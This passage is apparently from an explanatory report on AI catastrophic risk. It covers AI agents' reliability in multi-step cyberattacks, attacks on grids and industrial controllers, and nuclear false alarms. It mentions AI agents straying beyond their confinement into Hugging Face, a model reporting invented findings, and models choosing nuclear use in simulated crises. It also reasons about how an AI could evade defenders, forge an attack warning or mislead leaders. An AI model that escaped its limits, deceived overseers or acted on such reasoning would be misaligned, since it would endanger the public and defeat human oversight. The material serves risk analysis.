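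- If p is 90 per cent, the chance is 0.90^32 ≈ 3 per cent.
- If p is 99 per cent, the chance is 0.99^32 ≈ 72 per cent.

An AI that gets each step right nine times out of ten would therefore almost never finish, but a fairly modest improvement would let it finish most of the time. Completing 3 runs in 10 implies a reliability of about 96.3 per cent per step, since 0.963^32 ≈ 0.3, and completing 6 in 10 implies about 98.4 per cent. On this model, Mythos Preview needed to improve by only about two percentage points per step to double its completions.

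The steps are probably not equally hard. If Mythos Preview had succeeded at every step 96.3 per cent of the time and stopped at its first failure, its unsuccessful runs would have lasted about 12 steps on average. They actually lasted nearly 18, which suggests it got stuck on a few difficult steps towards the end, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

A bigger problem is that the formula treats every error as final. A capable agent reads the result of each command, notices when one has failed and tries again. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, always notices a failure and gets one more try. If the tries are independent, both fail only 1 per cent of the time, so the agent's chance of finishing rises from 3 per cent to 72 per cent. A third try would raise it to about 97 per cent.

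Retrying helps only if the agent notices its errors. If it overlooks one failure in ten, a single retry gets it to only about 54 per cent. Claude's invented findings were such a handicap in 2025 because an agent that thinks a useless password works has no reason to look for another. Retrying also doesn't help if the agent is incapable of a step, unless it can find a way round.

Newer models seem to recover from errors better. The security company Irregular tests models on complete attacks, including recovery from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent for that model, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges in a separate test on real software and hardware.

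When defenders are watching, a single error can end an attack. An agent that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time and can retry without limit will always finish eventually if nobody is watching. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of alerting someone who ends the attack, the agent's chance of completing 32 steps drops to about 49 per cent. If defenders catch half of its failures, the chance drops to about 18 per cent. An agent could therefore score perfectly on an unwatched network and much lower on a well-watched one. But an attacker who tried 30 companies, with an 18 per cent chance at each, would still expect to succeed at about five of them.

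### How quickly the limits are moving

METR measures progress on long tasks with a time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers first record how long skilled people take to do each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR (2026) explained in February that it needed longer ones to keep up with the models. In November 2026, METR put the best public models' time horizon at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). In March 2025 it had been about an hour. METR estimates that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. If that continued for another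 year, models could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

These are largely software tasks whose answers a computer can check, and no one is trying to stop the model. The figure refers to a 50 per cent chance of success, and the time horizon for 80 per cent is shorter. A 50 per cent success rate would be useless for many jobs, but it may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again. The pace is close to the AI Security Institute's spring estimate for cyber tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months.

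OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached this level. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI later confirmed the rating, which none of its models had received before.

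### Safety arguments that expire

Limits on what AI can do are still an important part of the case that current systems are safe. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In a review published that October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough. METR gave less weight to their training or to the company's safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

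This kind of argument is that a catastrophe would require an ability the AI lacks. It may be sound when it is made, but unlike the argument that nobody can predict the weather a year ahead, it depends on a fact about one generation of models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than doubled between July 2026 and early December. METR's conclusion could still hold for the newer models, but someone would have to test them to find out.

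The limits may also disappear from one model to the next with little warning. The chance of finishing a long attack depends on the reliability of every step, so a model can improve for some time and still fail almost every run, then succeed in most of them after a small further gain. Something like this may have happened on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of them.

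Better safeguards could replace the protection that models' weakness used to provide, but they need testing against each new model. OpenAI's confinement had presumably looked adequate for less persistent agents. Anyone relying on models being too weak would need to reassess them every few months, using tests that the newest models cannot already pass. Such tests are getting hard to find. The first models to solve Zero Energy did so in every run they completed.

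## Attacks on power grids and industrial equipment

Maersk recovered its computers after NotPetya by reinstalling software, but a burnt-out generator needs physical repair, which takes longer. Power stations, waterworks and factories rely on industrial control systems, which are computers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. Many of these are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small, sturdy computers that read sensors and switch machinery on and off. An attacker who takes over a controller can send it harmful commands, but needs to know what each command will do to the attached machinery.

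### Stuxnet

The worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, broke centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis by the security company Symantec, describes how the worm changed the code in Siemens controllers and hid the changes from the engineers. The new code made the centrifuges' motors run too fast for a while and, weeks later, slow almost to a stop. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates that the worm may have destroyed about a tenth of the centrifuges installed there. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

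The control computers at Natanz were not connected to outside networks, so Stuxnet reached them on removable drives that somebody carried in. Symantec traced the first infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The worm eventually infected about 100,000 computers worldwide, but it did physical damage only where it detected a particular arrangement of controllers and motor drives. Its makers could not rely on sending it new instructions inside the plant, so they had to build everything it needed into the program beforehand.

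To get that right, the attackers apparently practised on real machines. *Israeli Test on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) reports that Israel tried the worm on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) describes American tests on machines that Libya had given up, and reports that officials at the White House later saw the rubble of a broken centrifuge. Both accounts rely largely on unnamed sources.

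If they are right, Stuxnet is the best example of Yarvin's claim that intelligence cannot replace experiment. Two governments with plenty of nuclear engineers still wanted to see a centrifuge break before they trusted their calculations. But their task was unusually hard, because the damage had to look like a series of accidents and a failed attempt would have warned Iran. An attacker who only wanted to stop the plant for a few days would probably not have needed a test rig.

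### The power cuts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) found that the attackers had probably been inside three power companies' networks for at least six months. They stole passwords and studied how the operators worked, then used the companies' own control software to open breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and disabled communications equipment so that the operators could not close the breakers again from their desks.

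Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their grids manually for months. The attackers needed patience and a good understanding of each company's system, but they did not invent anything or break any heavy equipment.

A more ambitious attack followed in December 2016, when a program now known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE opened breakers at a large substation near Kyiv without a person controlling it. Part of the city lost power for about an hour. Slowik (2019), in *CRASHOVERRIDE*, argues that the power cut was only the first stage. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, devices that disconnect a line when the current becomes dangerous. Had this worked, operators rushing to restore power by hand would have lacked that protection, and the equipment might have been damaged.

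That stage failed because of a mistake in the malware's code, and AI systems are already good at finding such mistakes. If Slowik has read the program correctly, the mistake saved Kyiv from something worse. But the stage might have failed even without it, since nobody knows whether a dangerous current would have followed.

### Poland in December 2025

The attacks on Poland on 29 December 2025 affected more places at once. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, lists at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that produces electricity and heat for almost half a million customers. Poland was having snowstorms at the time. The attackers demanded no money, and CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson.

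The attackers got into the wind and solar farms through equipment that accepted remote connections from the internet with only a password. They then damaged the controllers that let grid companies monitor and operate each site remotely. Many of these controllers still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some, which made them restart repeatedly, and deleted all the files on others. The grid companies lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and solar panels kept producing electricity.

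CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted generation too. But losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid in that day's conditions, because the sites were small relative to the whole system. The grid companies also usually required the sites to communicate over a simple, restricted link, which made it harder for an intruder to move from a farm into a grid company's network.

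At the large heating plant, suspicious activity had begun at least nine months earlier. The attackers had stolen passwords and studied the industrial systems. When they tried to wipe the plant's computers, its security software detected and blocked the attack.

At a second heating plant, which serves 50,000 people, the attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026). The staff responded quickly, so the outage was short and nobody lost heating.

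CERT Polska blames the attacks on a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed them, with moderate confidence, to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026).

### How separate the control systems really are

Investigators took more than three months to work out how the intruders had reached the smaller plant's controls. They had come through a private part of a mobile phone network, which companies use to connect devices without exposing them to the public internet. A mistake in the settings let any device on that private network contact any other. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack by this route, but it found the same settings at other Polish organisations and believes they are common abroad.

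A forgotten mobile link would help an AI more than a memory stick would, because the AI could learn from the result of each attempt. No results come back across a real air gap, and the strongest models need far more computing power than a plant's control computers have. To cross one, an AI would have to do what Stuxnet's makers did and put its whole plan into a small program in advance. It might write a better program than they did, but it would have no chance to correct its mistakes.

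### AI systems in simulated plants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a simulated industrial network, Cooling Tower, in which an attack takes seven steps. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the attack in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial part, so its failure was poor evidence that it couldn't attack the industrial controls. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 got stuck in the same area.

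AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If all seven steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, the model would have succeeded at each step about 84 per cent of the time, since 0.84^7 ≈ 0.3. The same overall success rate on the Institute's 32-step office network implied about 96 per cent per step, so Cooling Tower's steps were probably harder. Nobody was defending the simulated plant, but models have improved a good deal since May, and the best of them could probably now succeed in well over 3 in 10 attempts.

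Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested planning instead. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, describes how it gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to put together the steps of an attack. Across 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, the results varied a lot:

- Three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time.
- Three others that Frenos also counted among the most advanced managed between 17.9 and 31.9 per cent.
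- The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2 per cent, and the best American one 5.2 per cent.

Frenos has not named the models, so outsiders can't check the ranking or see why the best three did better. Nobody carried out the plans, and a plan that looks complete on paper may fail on unusual equipment. But the researchers used a fairly simple set-up and think a better one would have raised the scores. The foreign open-weight result is perhaps the most worrying, since nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released.

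### Attacks on controllers in 2026

In late July 2026, hackers attacked the equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Other states were affected too. Some utilities told people to boil their water, and some disconnected their systems and ran them by hand (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Around the same time, hackers backed by Iran reportedly got into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the national supply.

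In August 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers in the wider campaign were using AI and public information to write programs that target these controllers. The attackers disguised the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. Their targets included the S7-300 and S7-400 series, which Stuxnet had also attacked. Many owners rely on outside contractors with remote access to the controllers, and may not realise that their equipment is exposed to the internet.

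It is less clear how much AI contributed to the water attacks. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, says the type of device in the warning played a key role in them. But the agencies describe the AI-written programs as tools for reconnaissance and preparation, probably for later disruption. According to KPRC AM 950's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026), the FBI was still warning water suppliers in November about attacks on their controllers, which had caused problems in several states.

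The AI-written programs can read and change a controller's memory. This still falls far short of Stuxnet, because the attacker also has to find out what each number in the memory controls, which could be the speed of a pump or the colour of a warning light. Changing numbers at random could well stop a plant but would not reliably destroy it.

### Which protections an AI would weaken

**Specialist knowledge** used to be one of the main barriers to these attacks, and AI is lowering that barrier faster than the others. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before attacking it. An AI can read the manuals in minutes. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities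 use.

**Differences between sites** also slow attackers down, since a program written for one plant may not work at another. They mattered less in Poland because so many farms had the same equipment and unchanged passwords. Where an operator's computer had a different password, the attackers tried to guess it, failed and left the machine undamaged. Their partly automated attack also went through the devices on a network in order and stopped when it failed on one. An AI agent would probably have looked for another way. Many agents could also study many plants at the same time, but differences between sites would still slow them down because some details of an old plant are not written down anywhere.

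**Protective devices** vary in how vulnerable they are to hacking. A valve that opens when the pressure rises needs no computer, so it can't be hacked, but many newer devices are computers themselves. In 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands to the relay that was supposed to protect it. The attackers in Poland also disabled protective relays in two places. An AI that finds software flaws will find them in these devices too.

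**Manual operation** is the protection that AI weakens least. The Ukrainian crews, the staff of the Polish heating plant and the American water utilities all kept services running or restored them by doing the computers' work by hand. This works only where the equipment still has manual controls and people know how to use them. The stations that connect Polish wind and solar farms to the grid normally have no staff on site. A utility can send crews to 30 of them in a day or two, but responding to an attack on thousands of sites would be much harder.

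Anyone who wants to break machinery precisely still needs to run experiments. An AI can run simulations, but a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements behind it, and testing on the victim's own equipment may alert the staff.

An AI could cause trouble by accident without any of this knowledge. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected messages, so even an unsuccessful attack may interrupt a process. An agent that strayed into a waterworks while looking for something else, as OpenAI's agents strayed into Hugging Face, could stop the pumps without knowing what they were. The interruption would probably be short, and staff could end it by disconnecting the network and switching to manual control.

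### Intruders who are already inside

Getting into a well-run power company and staying there takes a long time, but some governments have apparently done it already. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. It describes a group called Volt Typhoon, which had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was there to prepare to disrupt equipment in a crisis or war with the United States, rather than mainly to spy. China denies involvement.

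The American intelligence agencies repeated this in their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, which describes a Chinese campaign to gain access to critical infrastructure in advance, for use in attacks during a conflict. The joint warning of August 2026 contains a similar judgement about the people attacking Siemens controllers, though it names no country.

Volt Typhoon stayed hidden mainly by using stolen passwords and the tools already installed on its victims' computers, so its activity looked like routine administration. This slow, careful work requires people to pay attention to many networks for years. "AI doesn't have the problem with patience," Harry Thomas of Frenos told Sabin. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin said AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily setting off alarms, but Google's investigators found that AI-run attacks leave plenty of traces.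 Both may be true, since reading files is harder to detect than breaking into systems, but a campaign like Volt Typhoon's would need agents that avoid detection at every stage.

Volt Typhoon has not caused blackouts, probably because China has had no reason to cause them yet. That sort of restraint depends on fear of retaliation. It would be less dependable if a criminal group gained the same access, or if an AI agent did by finding the same stolen passwords.

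### Transformers and lasting damage

The blackouts in Ukraine ended within hours because the equipment survived. The main way to make a blackout last would be to destroy large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it again at the other end. They can weigh up to 400 tons, and manufacturers usually build them to order, so one utility often cannot use another's spare, according to the US Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014). The wait for a new one has grown to between 80 and 210 weeks, or about one and a half to four years, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times* (2024).

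Smith (2014), in *U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack*, reports a calculation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that losing nine critical substations on a very hot day could black out the whole country. According to an internal memo, the grid might be down for 18 months or more if a transformer factory were also destroyed. The commission did not publish the calculation, so it is hard to know how much the result depends on worst-case assumptions.

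Experience so far is more reassuring. In April 2013, gunmen shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power, avoided a major blackout and got the substation working again in under a month. Many damaged transformers can be repaired, and grids have some spare capacity.

No publicly known cyberattack has ever destroyed a large transformer. Large transformers heat up slowly, which gives operators time to notice, and an attacker would have to defeat the protection at each site. Destroying transformers at nine carefully chosen substations at once would be much harder than any of the attacks in Ukraine or Poland. AI could supply the labour and much of the technical knowledge, but it could not easily supply transformers to test the attack on, and an untested method might only trip a safety switch.

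But a power cut doesn't have to last for months to pass the threshold for serious harm. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses without electricity, some for several days. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from the cold. The weather caused that disaster and made repairs harder, but attackers can also time a power cut for bad weather, as those in Poland did when they chose a week of snow.

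## Nuclear false alarms and the chain from warning to launch

A nuclear war could kill millions of people, far more than the hundreds a blackout in bad weather can kill, so states with nuclear weapons guard them far more heavily than any power company guards its turbines. Most of these safeguards exist to stop someone without authority from launching a weapon. They offer less protection if leaders who have that authority believe a false alarm. Machines much simpler than today's AI systems have produced several false alarms.

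### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, showed a massive attack, with more than 200 missiles apparently on their way from submarines. The computers automatically passed the warning to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The data came from a simulated attack used for testing and had somehow got into the live system.

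*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), by a White House aide, relays an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. But some sensors also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. They ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD's own assessment took eight minutes.

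By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard. No nuclear forces went on higher alert.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion, because nobody knows how the test data reached the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

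### The faulty chip of 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, then 200. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes what followed. Six minutes after the first warning, the display showed 2,020 missiles. After another six minutes, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards it showed 220 that had apparently landed.

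Brown was reporting on his own department's system, but two senators also investigated. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
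- Different command posts were receiving very different numbers.

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip worth 46 cents was replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending out. On 6 June they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

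The alert grew despite the officers' doubts. On 3 June the duty officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference triggered its own routine procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. The GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators seem right that a launch was not close, since starting an engine is easy to undo and nobody had proposed firing anything. But Soviet officers might have detected the American preparations without knowing the reason. According to the National Security Archive, when journalists asked whether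 this could set off a chain reaction, an American defence official would not promise that it couldn't.

### The Soviet satellite warning of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at the bunker near Moscow that received the warnings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above an American missile base. The sun, the base and the satellite happened to be in line that night.

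Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm, though he could not be sure he was right. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he didn't believe anyone would start a war with only five. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, adds that neither telescopes nor radar had confirmed the launches, although the computer had rated the warning as highly reliable.

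Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, disputes the common claim that Petrov saved the world. He told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button", because Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch and the Soviet leaders would have waited for better evidence. The article Podvig co-wrote in 2000 had called the incident "all but disastrous", so even specialists evidently find the danger hard to judge.

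The false warnings of 1980 and 1983 were unconvincing. An AI that wanted to fake an attack would know to show hundreds of missiles, in a plausible order, with the same numbers on every screen. The 1979 alarm was closer to a deliberate forgery because it came from a simulation designed to resemble an attack, and it briefly misled NORAD's staff. They had a second source of information that the simulation had not affected. A clever forger could remove the other grounds for doubt fairly easily, but would have to corrupt that second source separately.

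### Why most alarms would be false even with perfect sensors

Suppose real attacks come once in 100 years, false alarms come once a year, and the sensors never miss an attack. In a century there would be 1 real alarm and 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real would be 1/101, or about 1 per cent. Because the sensors already detect every attack, only reducing false alarms would improve this figure.

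The American records contain many more than one alarm a year. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. At that rate, if there were one real attack a century, about 1 in 9,800 conferences would concern a real attack. Four cases went to the next level, where senior commanders join the discussion, and about 1 in 270 cases at that level would be real. No case reached the final level, which includes the president.

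Checking a second, independent source makes a confirmed alarm much more likely to be real. If the second source wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, only 0.1 false alarms per century would get past both sources, compared with 1 real one, so about 91 per cent of confirmed alarms would be real. But if a single fault or attacker could corrupt both sources in one false alarm out of ten, only about 9 per cent would be real. An AI that merged the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them might create this shared weakness.

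The calculation also changes in a crisis. If leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack this month, and the chance of a false alarm in any month is about 8 per cent, an alarm is slightly more likely to be real than false. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous when relations are already bad, and an AI trying to cause a war could wait for a crisis.

Repeated false alarms could lead officers to ignore a real one, which an attacker might want. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let that happen.

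### What an AI would need at each link

To fake an attack through the sensors, an AI would have to make instruments that work on different physical principles show the same nonexistent missiles. In 1980 the satellites and some radars sent their data straight to four command posts, which also received NORAD's analysis. An attacker would have had to alter the data and the analysis so that they matched, and keep them matching throughout the missiles' supposed flight. This would take skill at breaking into computers and, even more, access to several closed military systems.

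An AI would need less ability to mislead officers if the military had installed it as an adviser. It would already have access and the officers' trust, and could mislead them simply by making a mistake. In 1980 an officer who saw odd numbers on a screen could compare them with the sensor readings. An AI's estimate that an attack is 95 per cent likely would be harder to check in a few minutes, particularly if nobody could explain how the AI had reached it.

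At the point of decision, the AI would have to influence a president or a small group of leaders. Probably no AI could persuade a leader to start a nuclear war for no reason, but a leader who already believed, on false evidence, that missiles were about to land would need much less persuading. Some leaders might also ask an AI for advice, which is worrying because language models have sometimes chosen to use nuclear weapons in simulated crises.

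A forged order would need one code to show that it came from someone entitled to give it and another to unlock the weapon, which cannot detonate otherwise. An AI could not work out either code by reasoning, so it would have to steal them or find a person who would hand them over. Launch systems are separated from public networks, which makes the codes harder to steal. Stuxnet crossed such a gap, but it did not have to bring a stolen code back out.

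The crew is the last step in the chain. Under the two-person rule, no one may carry out a critical step alone, and in an American missile launch centre two officers have to turn their keys together. This protects against one officer who is disloyal, confused or under an AI's influence, but much less against an order with valid codes. Both officers receive the same message and check that the order is genuine, not whether the president had good reasons for giving it. If an AI used a false alarm to deceive the president into ordering a launch, it would not need to influence the crew, because their duty would be to carry out the order.

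### Russia's slower chain, and Perimeter

The Soviet Union arranged its chain differently, in several stages, because its planners had considered and rejected launching as soon as their warning system detected an attack. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that Soviet radars could not detect missiles early enough to leave time for a decision, and that the planners expected enough of their own missiles to survive for a retaliatory strike.

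1. The warning system raises an alarm, and officers evaluate it.
2. The duty officer at the General Staff sets up a call that is believed to include the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they send a preliminary command from portable terminals. In peacetime the weapons physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes it possible to send them one.
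4. The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.
5. The leaders may then order a launch, or decide not to.

An AI that faked a satellite warning might get as far as the preliminary command, but to get further it would also have to fake nuclear explosions. The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though nobody can test whether they succeeded.

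Waiting is also risky because the first explosions might kill everyone able to give the launch order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to address this. It uses special missiles that transmit the order directly to the silos as they fly, bypassing the rest of the chain. The preliminary command can authorise a reserve command post to use Perimeter if nuclear explosions have occurred and the post has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

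Perimeter is often called the Dead Hand, after the idea that it would fire by itself once certain conditions were met. Podvig writes that Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but it lacked support among the leaders and the system never operated that way. Somebody in the chain still had to assess the situation. It is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. The National Security Archive describes a few people in an underground bunker and calls the system semi-automatic, so the human check may have been weak.

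Russia's current procedures may involve less waiting before a launch. Since 2020, its published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on receipt of "reliable data" about a missile launch, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these statements may be partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the old reasons for waiting still apply. If he is wrong, one of the best protections against a false alarm is now weaker.

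### Misleading people instead of seizing weapons

To seize control of nuclear weapons, an AI would have to obtain codes, break into closed networks and get past or replace the crews. These barriers exist to prevent such a seizure, and superior intelligence would help overcome only some of them. Misleading the people in charge is easier, because they already have the codes and the crews already obey them. An AI can also mislead them unintentionally.

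Lohn and Geist (2018), of the American policy institute RAND, argued in *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability* that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war without ever controlling a weapon. They drew on three workshops in 2017, where specialists in AI and nuclear security discussed the years up to 2040.

Geist and Lohn (2018) report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War* that the participants disagreed about an AI adviser. Some thought it could reduce human error. Others feared that a government would adopt it too early, or that an enemy could hack it, corrupt its training data or feed it false inputs. Some wanted only humans to make such decisions, which others called unrealistic.

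Workshop participants also considered an AI that could find an enemy's hidden missile launchers. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early. Some of the AI researchers doubted that such an AI would work, because the country hiding its launchers could learn to fool it. But Geist and Lohn point out that a country might fire early even if the AI doesn't work, as long as it believes the AI does. Because the danger comes from governments' fear, limits on the AI's real abilities would do little to reduce it.

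Each workshop was a discussion among 15 to 19 people, so the workshops show which risks specialists took seriously but not how likely those risks are. A more recent RAND analysis, from November 2025, concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly. It noted that leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight add protection. The three false alarms partly support this, since people stopped all of them. But those people had working sensors to consult, and none of the alarms came during a war between the two sides.

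### Whether a nuclear war started by AI could kill everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the narrower question of whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. As Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans*, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change.

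The researchers concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too widely spread for the explosions to reach them all. Fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. They could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases.

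In their view, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of killing everyone
- control over the physical systems involved, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Critics reply that a catastrophe short of extinction is bad enough to be worth preventing. That seems plainly right, and Vermeer, who calls such a war "cataclysmic", does not deny it, but his team set out to study a different question. Some critics add that an AI in control of society could kill the survivors later by other means. This is a reasonable objection to judging the risk of extinction by one nuclear war alone, but it assumes that the AI has already gained enormous power.

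A false alarm could lead to war without any of the four requirements being met. The AI need not want anyone dead, control any missiles, knowingly deceive anyone, or survive the war. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a nuclear war might. The study is therefore reassuring about human extinction, but it barely addresses whether a limited AI could contribute to the deaths of millions.

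### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement sets out no way to check whether either side complies, and it covers the decision but not the warnings and advice that lead to it.

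The American "in the loop" policy is somewhat broader, since it also covers the information that reaches the president. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that the Biden administration restated the policy around the time of an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Congress took a similar position in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under the act, AI should not weaken the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision, but neither the act nor the administration's statement bars AI from the warning system.

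The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among specialists who met in Washington in February 2026. They said AI is already part of the chain from warning to launch. They listed eight areas in which the military uses or might use it, including monitoring for launches, advising leaders, drafting war plans, routing messages and predicting when equipment will need repair. They considered using AI for research fairly safe and using it to advise on decisions potentially extremely dangerous. The United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces over ten years, and a large part of the work is replacing old command and communications equipment. Some proposals would use commercial systems.

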